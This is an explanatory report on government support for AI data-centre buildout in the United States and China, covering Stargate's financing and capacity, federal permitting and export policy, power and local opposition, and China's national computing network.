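# Government-backed AI infrastructure and the race between the United States, China and the European Union

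## What AI infrastructure is and what it means to call it a race

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment behind artificial intelligence (AI): specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the power, cooling and networks they need. Private companies own most of it and are adding to it quickly. *AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double the share before the boom. The US, Chinese and EU governments support the building with money, law and diplomacy, and many officials, above all in the United States, justify that support as part of a race for leadership in AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per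 cent.

### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers for AI work. The central component is the AI chip, a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, though Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own chips. Each processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Both parts come from very few suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead in HBM, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute.

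Engineers pack the chips tightly because chips working on the same model must constantly exchange results. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators in reserve. By Epoch AI's figures, roughly 41 of every 100 watts that enter a typical Nvidia-based site at peak load reach the GPUs. Other server parts use about 22 watts, and switches and other computing equipment use about 9. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses account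 for the remaining 28 or so.

Electricity supply therefore largely decides where these sites go. Epoch AI projected that US AI data centres would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of US power generation and 2.5 per cent of China's, but half of France's and nine-tenths of Britain's. A European country can host a few very large sites but could not match the American total without rebuilding its electricity system.

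### Training, inference and the returns to compute

AI systems use computing power, or compute, for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing vast amounts of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and at the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, it accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute, while experiments and abandoned models accounted for much of the rest.

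One answer from a model takes about 100 trillion calculations, so a trillion answers take as much computation as a training run. A billion people who each send ten messages a day would receive a trillion answers in 100 days. This rough estimate agrees with Stanford HAI's observation that, within months, serving a popular model can use more energy than training it did. A government that pays for data centres may be paying for the development of new models, the everyday use of existing ones, or both.

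Training and inference also differ in where they can happen. Training needs thousands of chips working in lockstep and is hard to move or divide, whereas operators can copy a finished model to many sites. A country does not need a data centre on its own soil to get quick replies from a chatbot, although Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, holds that inference must stay near its users. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, by Epoch AI's calculation, while a long answer takes around ten seconds to generate. The better argument for a domestic data centre is control. Capacity that a state can rely on without another state's permission is usually called sovereign compute.

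Companies build on this scale because larger training runs have tended to produce better models, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much of the improvement compute explains. They used the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro to estimate how performance varied with training compute, release period and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The training compute of the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while techniques shared across the field gave the equivalent of a 7.5-fold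 increase in compute.

Compute matters less among lower-ranked models. Across all 809 models, it explained only about a third of the variation in scores, and among major developers the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. A developer with few chips can therefore match earlier results but may still struggle to exceed the best current ones.

The frontier figure is somewhat uncertain because leading companies no longer publish the parameter counts and data sizes needed to calculate training compute, so numbers for the top models rest on outside estimates. The sample also stops in March 2025. There may be an error in the opposite direction too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that some techniques help only at large scale. If so, part of the apparent progress in methods is a by-product of compute budgets that grew about fourfold a year.

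### Two units and a conversion

Chips differ so much that simply counting them means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format common in frontier training, by the H100's speed of 1.979 quadrillion operations per second. A chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two H100e. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so Nvidia's H200, which the think tank IFP describes as essentially an H100 with more memory, still counts as only one H100e.

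The other common unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, which measures how much electricity a site can draw. Seattle uses about one gigawatt on average. Some published figures cover only the computing equipment (IT power), while others cover the whole site (facility power), which is typically 20 to 40 per cent higher at peak.

The amount of compute per gigawatt varies between sites. In Epoch AI's late-2026 estimates, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e, or about 0.8 million per gigawatt. Amazon's site has more power but less compute, so gigawatts alone are a poor guide to who is ahead. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion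 is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for construction, land and utility works.

### What governments contribute

Governments can help a data centre along in several ways, and only some of them appear as public spending.

| Form of backing | What the state does | Does it cost public money? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and equity | Pays part of the cost, or buys shares in the project | Yes, though shares may earn some of it back |
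| Guaranteed purchases | Promises to buy computing time or AI services | Yes, over the life of the contract, in return for a service |
| Land and permits | Offers public land; shortens planning and environmental reviews | Little, unless the land goes below its market price |
| Grid access | Speeds up connections; approves new lines and power plants | Often none from the budget, but other customers may pay |
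| Tax relief | Waives or reduces taxes on property, equipment or profits | Yes, as lost revenue |
| Trade policy and diplomacy | Promotes exports, restricts sales to rivals, negotiates deals abroad | Mostly staff time, plus any tariffs it gives up or export finance it provides |

The White House's list of AI measures includes two orders of 23 July 2025 that are among the cheaper measures in the table. One speeds up federal permits for data centres, and the other promotes exports of American AI technology. Local authorities often provide tax relief, as in the abatement agreement for the Goodnight data centre in Texas.

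Grid access is the hardest to price. In some US regions, utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecasts of demand, so a forecast of AI growth can raise household bills before anyone builds a data centre, as the think tank ITIF explains in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026). Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 per cent in the year to early 2026, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, had a much smaller increase despite heavy data-centre demand. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in the states with the most data centres often rose more slowly than the national average. Household bills seem to depend on market rules at least as much as on the number of data centres.

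An announced investment may include little public money, and a project that receives none may still have been impossible to build without a permit or a power line.

### The race framing

The idea that states are in a race over AI took hold in 2017. That July, China's State Council published *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which called for China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the translation quoted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018). American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a federal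 commission under Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, urged more AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people at most mental tasks. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a private data-centre venture. In February the European Commission announced InvestAI, the investment programme behind the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

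Companies did much to spread the framing, and they gained from it. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says the framing helps US firms win government support. These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims, though they don't prove the claims false.

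Calling the buildup of AI infrastructure a race involves four assumptions: that there is a finish line or a lasting advantage to be won, that compute decides who wins it, that the rivals have the same goal, and that delay is harmful. A person can accept some of these without accepting the others, so later sections test each one separately.

Officials have at least two ideas of what winning the race means. One is reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AI systems would then help design better AI systems, progress would feed on itself, and whoever started first would pull permanently ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this possibility seriously but also records doubts. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to blunt even a very capable AI's military advantage, and other analysts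 expect espionage to erase any lead. The other idea is winning market share. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan*, the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The two ideas favor opposing chip policies, since people who expect a race to AGI want to keep Nvidia's chips out of China, while those who want market share have a reason to sell them there.

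The results of Mertens and colleagues are good but limited evidence for the claim about compute. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it. But such access may be necessary for a lead without being enough to secure one, and the falling cost of any fixed level of performance helps those behind to catch up. Compute could therefore determine who reaches a given level of performance first but do little to stop others from reaching it later.

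The claim that China has the same goal looks weaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Transformer reports that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But China's ambitions of 2017 point the other way, as do statements by the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they are pursuing AGI. Published plans are also imperfect evidence of intentions, and Beijing's spending may be better evidence.

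Politicians from both parties in Washington support the claim that delay is harmful. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). How much a delay matters depends on what the winner gains. If the first country to reach AGI dominates for good, a few months could be worth almost any sacrifice. If the winner gains market share, a delay of a few months means losing some sales and perhaps some influence over standards, and a government can weigh that loss against the benefits of the extra time. Haste is also risky. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners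 on safety. Rendall and colleagues fear that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which would harm the winner of the race as much as the loser.

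## The United States: Stargate and federal support for data centres

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, and the American project most closely associated with talk of an AI race. Donald Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion "immediately". It mentioned no public money, but some early coverage, such as ITPro's *Stargate project*, presented the whole sum as government funding. By late 2026 OpenAI had more than ten gigawatts of capacity under contract and roughly one gigawatt running at Stargate's flagship site.

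### Who pays for Stargate

Stargate's named founding investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. MGX was the only one of the four with a government behind it. SoftBank was initially responsible for the project's finances and OpenAI for its operations.

Stargate operates through a series of contracts. Developers such as Crusoe and Vantage construct the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Oracle owns the computing hardware at most sites and SoftBank owns it at the rest. OpenAI pays to use the hardware. In the largest contract, OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW of data centre capacity, a deal that OpenAI (2025) valued at more than $300 billion over five years. Much of that money would reimburse Oracle for chips and buildings, so adding it to Oracle's own investment would count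 the same data centres twice.

Nvidia also helps finance the sites that use its chips. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure. Altman told reporters that OpenAI could then "pay as we go" instead of buying chips up front, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters, a $400B challenge* (2025).

Nvidia's role grew in August 2026, when OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of lost value. Governments often give such guarantees to projects they consider strategic, but this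 one comes from a supplier whose own sales depend on the project.

But the federal government does have a role in the Ohio campus, and its trade diplomacy may have helped the project more than any federal grant. The site is a former US Department of Energy uranium plant. In February 2026 the Trump administration named a $33 billion gas power plant there, to be operated by SB Energy, among the first projects under Japan's pledge to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

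### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

OpenAI has given different deadlines for Stargate's ten-gigawatt target. The founding announcement gave only a dollar figure. In September 2025 OpenAI described a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" that it expected to secure in full by the end of the year. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gave the deadline as 2029 and reported that the company had already passed 10 GW, adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. If the total was only slightly above 10 GW, OpenAI had about 7 GW at the end of January and so probably missed its original 2025 deadline.

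OpenAI also changed what it counted. The ten gigawatts are signed contracts, and Stargate has become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Two of the ten gigawatts come from Amazon, which was not a founding partner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, complains that OpenAI reached its goal by "completely changing the field on which they play". That is a fair criticism of the original venture, but it matters less for OpenAI's supply of compute, because OpenAI can train models equally well on rented capacity.

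Epoch AI reviewed the Stargate sites in April 2026 using satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. It found activity at seven, with a combined planned capacity of over 9 GW, about the peak demand of New York City. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, at about 0.6 GW, with four of its eight buildings in use. Five others had target dates in late 2028. The seventh, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment, and Epoch AI expected no more than 0.3 GW of computing there.

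| Stage | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Under contract to OpenAI | More than 10 GW | April 2026 |
| Planned at the seven Stargate sites | More than 9 GW | April 2026 |
| Running at Abilene | 0.6 GW | April 2026 |
| Running at Abilene | About 1.0 to 1.2 GW | Late 2026 |
| Planned power supply for the newly leased Ohio campus | At least 10 GW, with the first 0.8 GW of computing due in 2028 | August 2026 |

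The rows overlap, so they should not be summed. All the figures are for facility power, which companies do not always report. Vantage lists 1.4 GW of IT power for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. The late-2026 figure for Abilene is similarly converted from Epoch AI's latest estimate of IT power there. Abilene has reached about a million H100-equivalents, the size that the April review projected for the finished site.

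The other large sites are still unfinished. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed the Doña Ana County campus as under construction, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2028. It would hold five times as much compute as Abilene. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects lag* that the two companies have been looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are running late.

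Even a site under construction can change hands. OpenAI planned to enlarge the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but dropped the expansion and moved the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site with the same developer. One company's cancellation may therefore leave total national capacity unchanged, and a new Stargate announcement may include capacity that another company would have used.

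### Permits and federal land

The main federal measures date from 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan and Trump signed the orders on permits and exports.

The permitting order, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. Projects can also qualify if their sponsors commit at least $500 million or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects them. Trump told agencies to speed up their reviews in several ways:

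- Agencies must find or create "categorical exclusions", classes of project that skip a full review under the National Environmental Policy Act.
- Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger such a review.
- Large projects can enter FAST-41, a programme that publishes a timetable for federal permits and tracks whether agencies keep to it.
- Wildlife agencies can assess ten years of common construction work at once, instead of one project at a time.

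These changes help most where a developer needs federal land, money or a permit, for example to build on wetlands. They do less for a privately funded data centre on private land, which may need no federal environmental review. State regulators decide many of the other permits. Texas, for example, approved the gas plant for Stargate's Shackelford County campus in November 2026, 16 months after Trump signed the order.

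The order also instructs the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, but it provides no money for them. All of this support is "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means Congress has to fund it.

Biden and Trump have both offered federal land for data centres. A week before leaving office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for gigawatt-scale data centres and new clean power plants, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Trump revoked that order, and his own version favours power that operators can run at any hour. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants but not wind or solar. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and then began to seek private developers, who are to finance the buildings.

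The Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also calls for a larger grid and recommends keeping old power plants open, upgrading transmission lines and connecting reliable new plants faster. These recommendations depend on later decisions by agencies, utilities and states. In return, the Defense Department would negotiate agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing resources in a national emergency. Such agreements would give the government a form of sovereign compute without paying to build it.

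### Exports and the Gulf

The export order treats the race as a contest for market share. Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards for sale abroad. The State Department and federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank then help arrange the deals. The plan offers these packages to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warns that buyers will otherwise turn to America's rivals. In October 2025 the Commerce Department opened the programme by asking companies how the packages should work. Foreign buyers gain access to American credit and diplomatic help, but sales of advanced chips still require permission under US export controls.

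The Gulf projects predate the export programme and are larger than anything it has put forward. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus. A week later OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank, Cisco and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data centre within the campus. G42 is to build the centre, OpenAI and Oracle are to run it, and the partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The US government's main contribution is permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

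Whether these projects strengthen the American position depends on what counts as winning. They spread American technology and keep Gulf money away from Chinese suppliers, which suits those who measure success by market share. Those who expect a race to AGI have more reason to worry, because a large data centre in Abu Dhabi is outside American territory and depends on a foreign government's goodwill. Such announcements are also provisional. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

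### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In this part of the federal programme, the government builds and uses AI itself. The Energy Department is to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into a single platform, on which researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

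The Energy Department announced more than $320 million for related work in December 2025 and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. It also plans to rely on companies for hardware. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Two of the eight buildings at Abilene hold the same number. Solstice would add little to the country's total computing power, but it would be a large improvement for American scientists, who have had little access to computing on this scale.

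### How officials and companies describe the contest

Officials describe these measures as moves in a contest with China. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and contrasted stagnant American energy capacity with China's rapid construction of its grid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the press release issued with the plan (White House, 2025). Goldman reported that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas told an audience at Abilene on 23 September 2025, "Message number one: America will beat China in the race for AI."

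Companies tend to use softer language. OpenAI's founding announcement promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and did not name China. OpenAI again referred to "U.S. AI leadership" when it announced the Oracle deal in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). At Abilene, where Cruz talked about China, Altman talked mostly about customers and said the whole site would not be enough "to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". By April 2026 OpenAI was arguing that the "countries and companies" able to build compute would help shape AI's future, which places its own commercial position alongside that of the United States.

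This language presents Europe as a customer and a regulator, seldom as a competitor. In Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit that included European leaders that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The Action Plan treats allies as markets for American systems and partners in keeping technology from China. A European government that wants sovereign compute might reasonably object that the American offer replaces one dependence with another.

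### Private spending beside federal spending

Sceptics see Stargate as private investment presented as a national project, and they have good evidence. Crusoe began building at Abilene in the second quarter of 2024, months before Trump won the presidential election. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there and sells access to the model. In September 2025 OpenAI thanked Trump for helping the project to advance "more quickly than expected", but a month earlier SoftBank's finance chief had admitted that it was behind schedule, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project*.

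Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to the analyst Charles Fitzgerald's count in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is up from just over $640 billion in their January guidance, and commonly cited estimates of about $670 billion are out of date. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year before. The total includes foreign sites and some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out Oracle, SoftBank and the specialist developers. At this rate the four companies spend about $2 billion a day, so the Energy Department's $320 million for the Genesis Mission equals about four hours of their spending.

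However, much federal help never appears as spending. A tax law of July 2025 allows companies to deduct the full cost of most equipment in its first year of use. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by up to $21 billion. The Treasury gets much of this back later, when the company has no deductions left to take on those servers, but the company has the use of the money until then. The law covers all industries, but it is probably worth far more to data-centre builders than any AI grant.

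Export licences and trade deals also cost the budget little, and Stargate UAE could not open without chips that Washington allows it to buy. Supporters of the race framing can rightly add that a data centre built for profit still strengthens the country that hosts it, but this does not show that the subsidy or the faster permit was necessary. Commercial demand explains most of what has happened at Abilene and most of the hyperscalers' spending. The case for a decisive government role is stronger in the Gulf and at the new Ohio campus, where diplomacy secured the permission or part of the money.

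### Power supply and local opposition

Another objection is that electricity supply and American voters hold back the buildout more than China does. Many of the reported delays have domestic causes. A $20 billion OpenAI project in Georgia that would use three times as much electricity as Atlanta stalled in August 2026 over a problem with its utility supply (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). Lordstown has banned further data centres. Residents near Abilene and in New Mexico have raised concerns about water, air pollution, tax breaks and the small number of permanent jobs. The county expects the New Mexico campus to employ 2,500 people during construction and 800 afterwards.

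At least three of the seven Stargate sites are to use their own gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity that would serve data centres directly, enough to supply 65 per cent of American homes. On-site plants save time but raise costs, and they move the dispute from the utility to the state's air regulator. The permit for the Shackelford County campus, for example, allows 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.6 GW, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas granted the new one only after a two-month halt in approvals for such plants.

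Public opinion has turned against the projects. In March 2026, 71 per cent of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. The Pew Research Center found in the summer that 54 per cent thought data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January. The midterm elections of November 2026 then brought a nationwide backlash against data-centre construction, according to Hess (2026) in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies*. Within days, OpenAI published a "community compact" in which it promised to change how it builds and renamed its data centres "compute campuses", according to Combs (2026) in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*. Nvidia shifted some of its attention to refitting small existing sites.

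Those who see a race can reasonably argue, as the Action Plan does, that if China can add power plants quickly and the United States cannot, American permits and power lines are part of the contest. Even on this argument, the obstacles are domestic. The argument also gives officials a reason to treat a town's complaint about water or electricity bills as a threat to national security, although the complaint may be correct whatever China does.

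So far, opposition has delayed and relocated projects more than it has stopped them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said after the midterm elections that the company's data-centre expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). In August, developers had nearly $90 billion of data centres under construction in Texas alone, as reported in Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center Construction*.

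State governments could have more effect than protesters. Thomas's firm, Cleanview, calculates that newly elected governors could pause 41 per cent of the country's planned data centres. One of them, Gina Hinojosa of Texas, promised during the campaign to pause all data-centre permits until new safeguards are in place. Hinojosa has since acknowledged that a governor cannot stop projects that already have permits. Data centres in Texas now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, and Thomas expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027.

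## China: the national computing network and domestic chips

The Chinese government has more say than the American one over where data centres go. Since 2022 it has steered them towards western and northern provinces with spare electricity, and in April 2026 the Communist Party's leaders included computing capacity, along with water supply and the power grid, in a national infrastructure programme. Companies, including state-owned telecom operators, still make most of the investment. At the end of September 2026 China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *2030年中国智能算力规模有望冲击10000EFLOPS* (2026), a report on the financial news site 东方财富网. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. The figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about half as fast as 8-bit, so the total equals roughly 2.6 million H100s. It covers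 all installed equipment, whether or not it is in use.

### Hubs, telecom operators and local governments

The main programme, "Eastern Data, Western Compute", began on 17 February 2022. It follows three earlier projects that move water, gas and electricity across the country (Hanso, *More Than Meets the AI*, 2025). Coastal cities generate much of the demand for computing, but their power is expensive and land is scarce. Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou have cheaper power and more land. The government chose eight regions as national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters within them. The hubs around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou keep work that needs an immediate response, such as guiding self-driving cars, while storage and model training can move west.

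Hub status brings investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, but also conditions. New data centres in Inner Mongolia must get more than 80 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources, directly or by buying certificates, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Hubs also have targets for energy efficiency and for how fully they use their facilities. The research firm BloombergNEF found that large projects now need national approval before construction starts. The US federal government has no comparable veto over privately funded data centres on private land.

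The largest investors include the three state-owned telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), the equipment maker Huawei, and Douyin, the Chinese business of ByteDance. The operators also run most of the networks that connect the sites. The central budget and very long-term government bonds help pay for national data infrastructure. An operator's data centre counts as company investment even though the state controls the operator, so public and private money are harder to separate in China than in the United States.

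Provinces and towns compete for the projects. In July 2026 Dongguan, in the southern province of Guangdong, announced a computing park worth 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a barren island, according to Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026). The little-known county of Jiashan, next to Shanghai, had just opened the first phase of a data centre worth 5 billion yuan. A month later Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186 billion yuan in a single day, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. These totals, like those in the American announcements, cover work that developers may change or abandon.

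The western provinces attract data centres mainly with cheap electricity. Renewable power in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Wind and solar farms there often produce more than the region can use, which keeps the price down. The state also lets data centres connect directly to those farms and is expanding the grid, with more than 5 trillion yuan of investment planned by 2030, according to 周's *国常会：要有效扩大国内需求，扎实推进“六张网”规划建设* (2026). Where electricity charges do not cover the cost of the new lines, data centres receive a subsidy that does not appear in any AI budget.

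The current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, adds the goal of a single national computing network. A customer in Shanghai would submit a job, software would find a data centre with suitable free machines, and fibre-optic lines would carry the data there and back. By the end of 2025 the delay between any two hubs was under 20 milliseconds, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). The national monitoring platform covers about 70 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, according to the state news agency 新华社's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). Such a network suits inference, storage and small jobs, but it is much less useful for training a frontier model, which needs its chips close together.

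The AI+ Initiative is meant to create users for this computing capacity. *国家信息化“十五五”规划：加快构建全国一体化算力网* (第一财经, 2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed in October 2026 how to extend the initiative and turn AI into "real productive forces". *算力网建设为中国西部撑起数字未来* (向, 2026) describes some ordinary industrial uses: an aluminium company in Guizhou saves tens of millions of yuan a year on energy with a predictive model, and a food company uses AI to stop its fermenting chillies from turning black.

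### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the details. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was leading the work. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, which would form one network by 2028. Huawei and other domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including AI chips. State companies were helping government agencies prepare the plan, according to *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (Nieuws.nl, 2026), a Dutch version of the Bloomberg story.

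Beijing does not appear to have adopted the plan by early December 2026. Officials have announced several measures for the computing network since June, but the published accounts include neither the 2 trillion yuan nor the 80 per cent rule. On 18 June the NDRC said that market forces would play "a decisive role" in the network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). On 11 September the State Council "studied" work on the network and "considered and approved" new rules for charitable foundations, according to 新华社's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施*. In official Chinese usage, "studied" means that ministers discussed a subject without passing anything.

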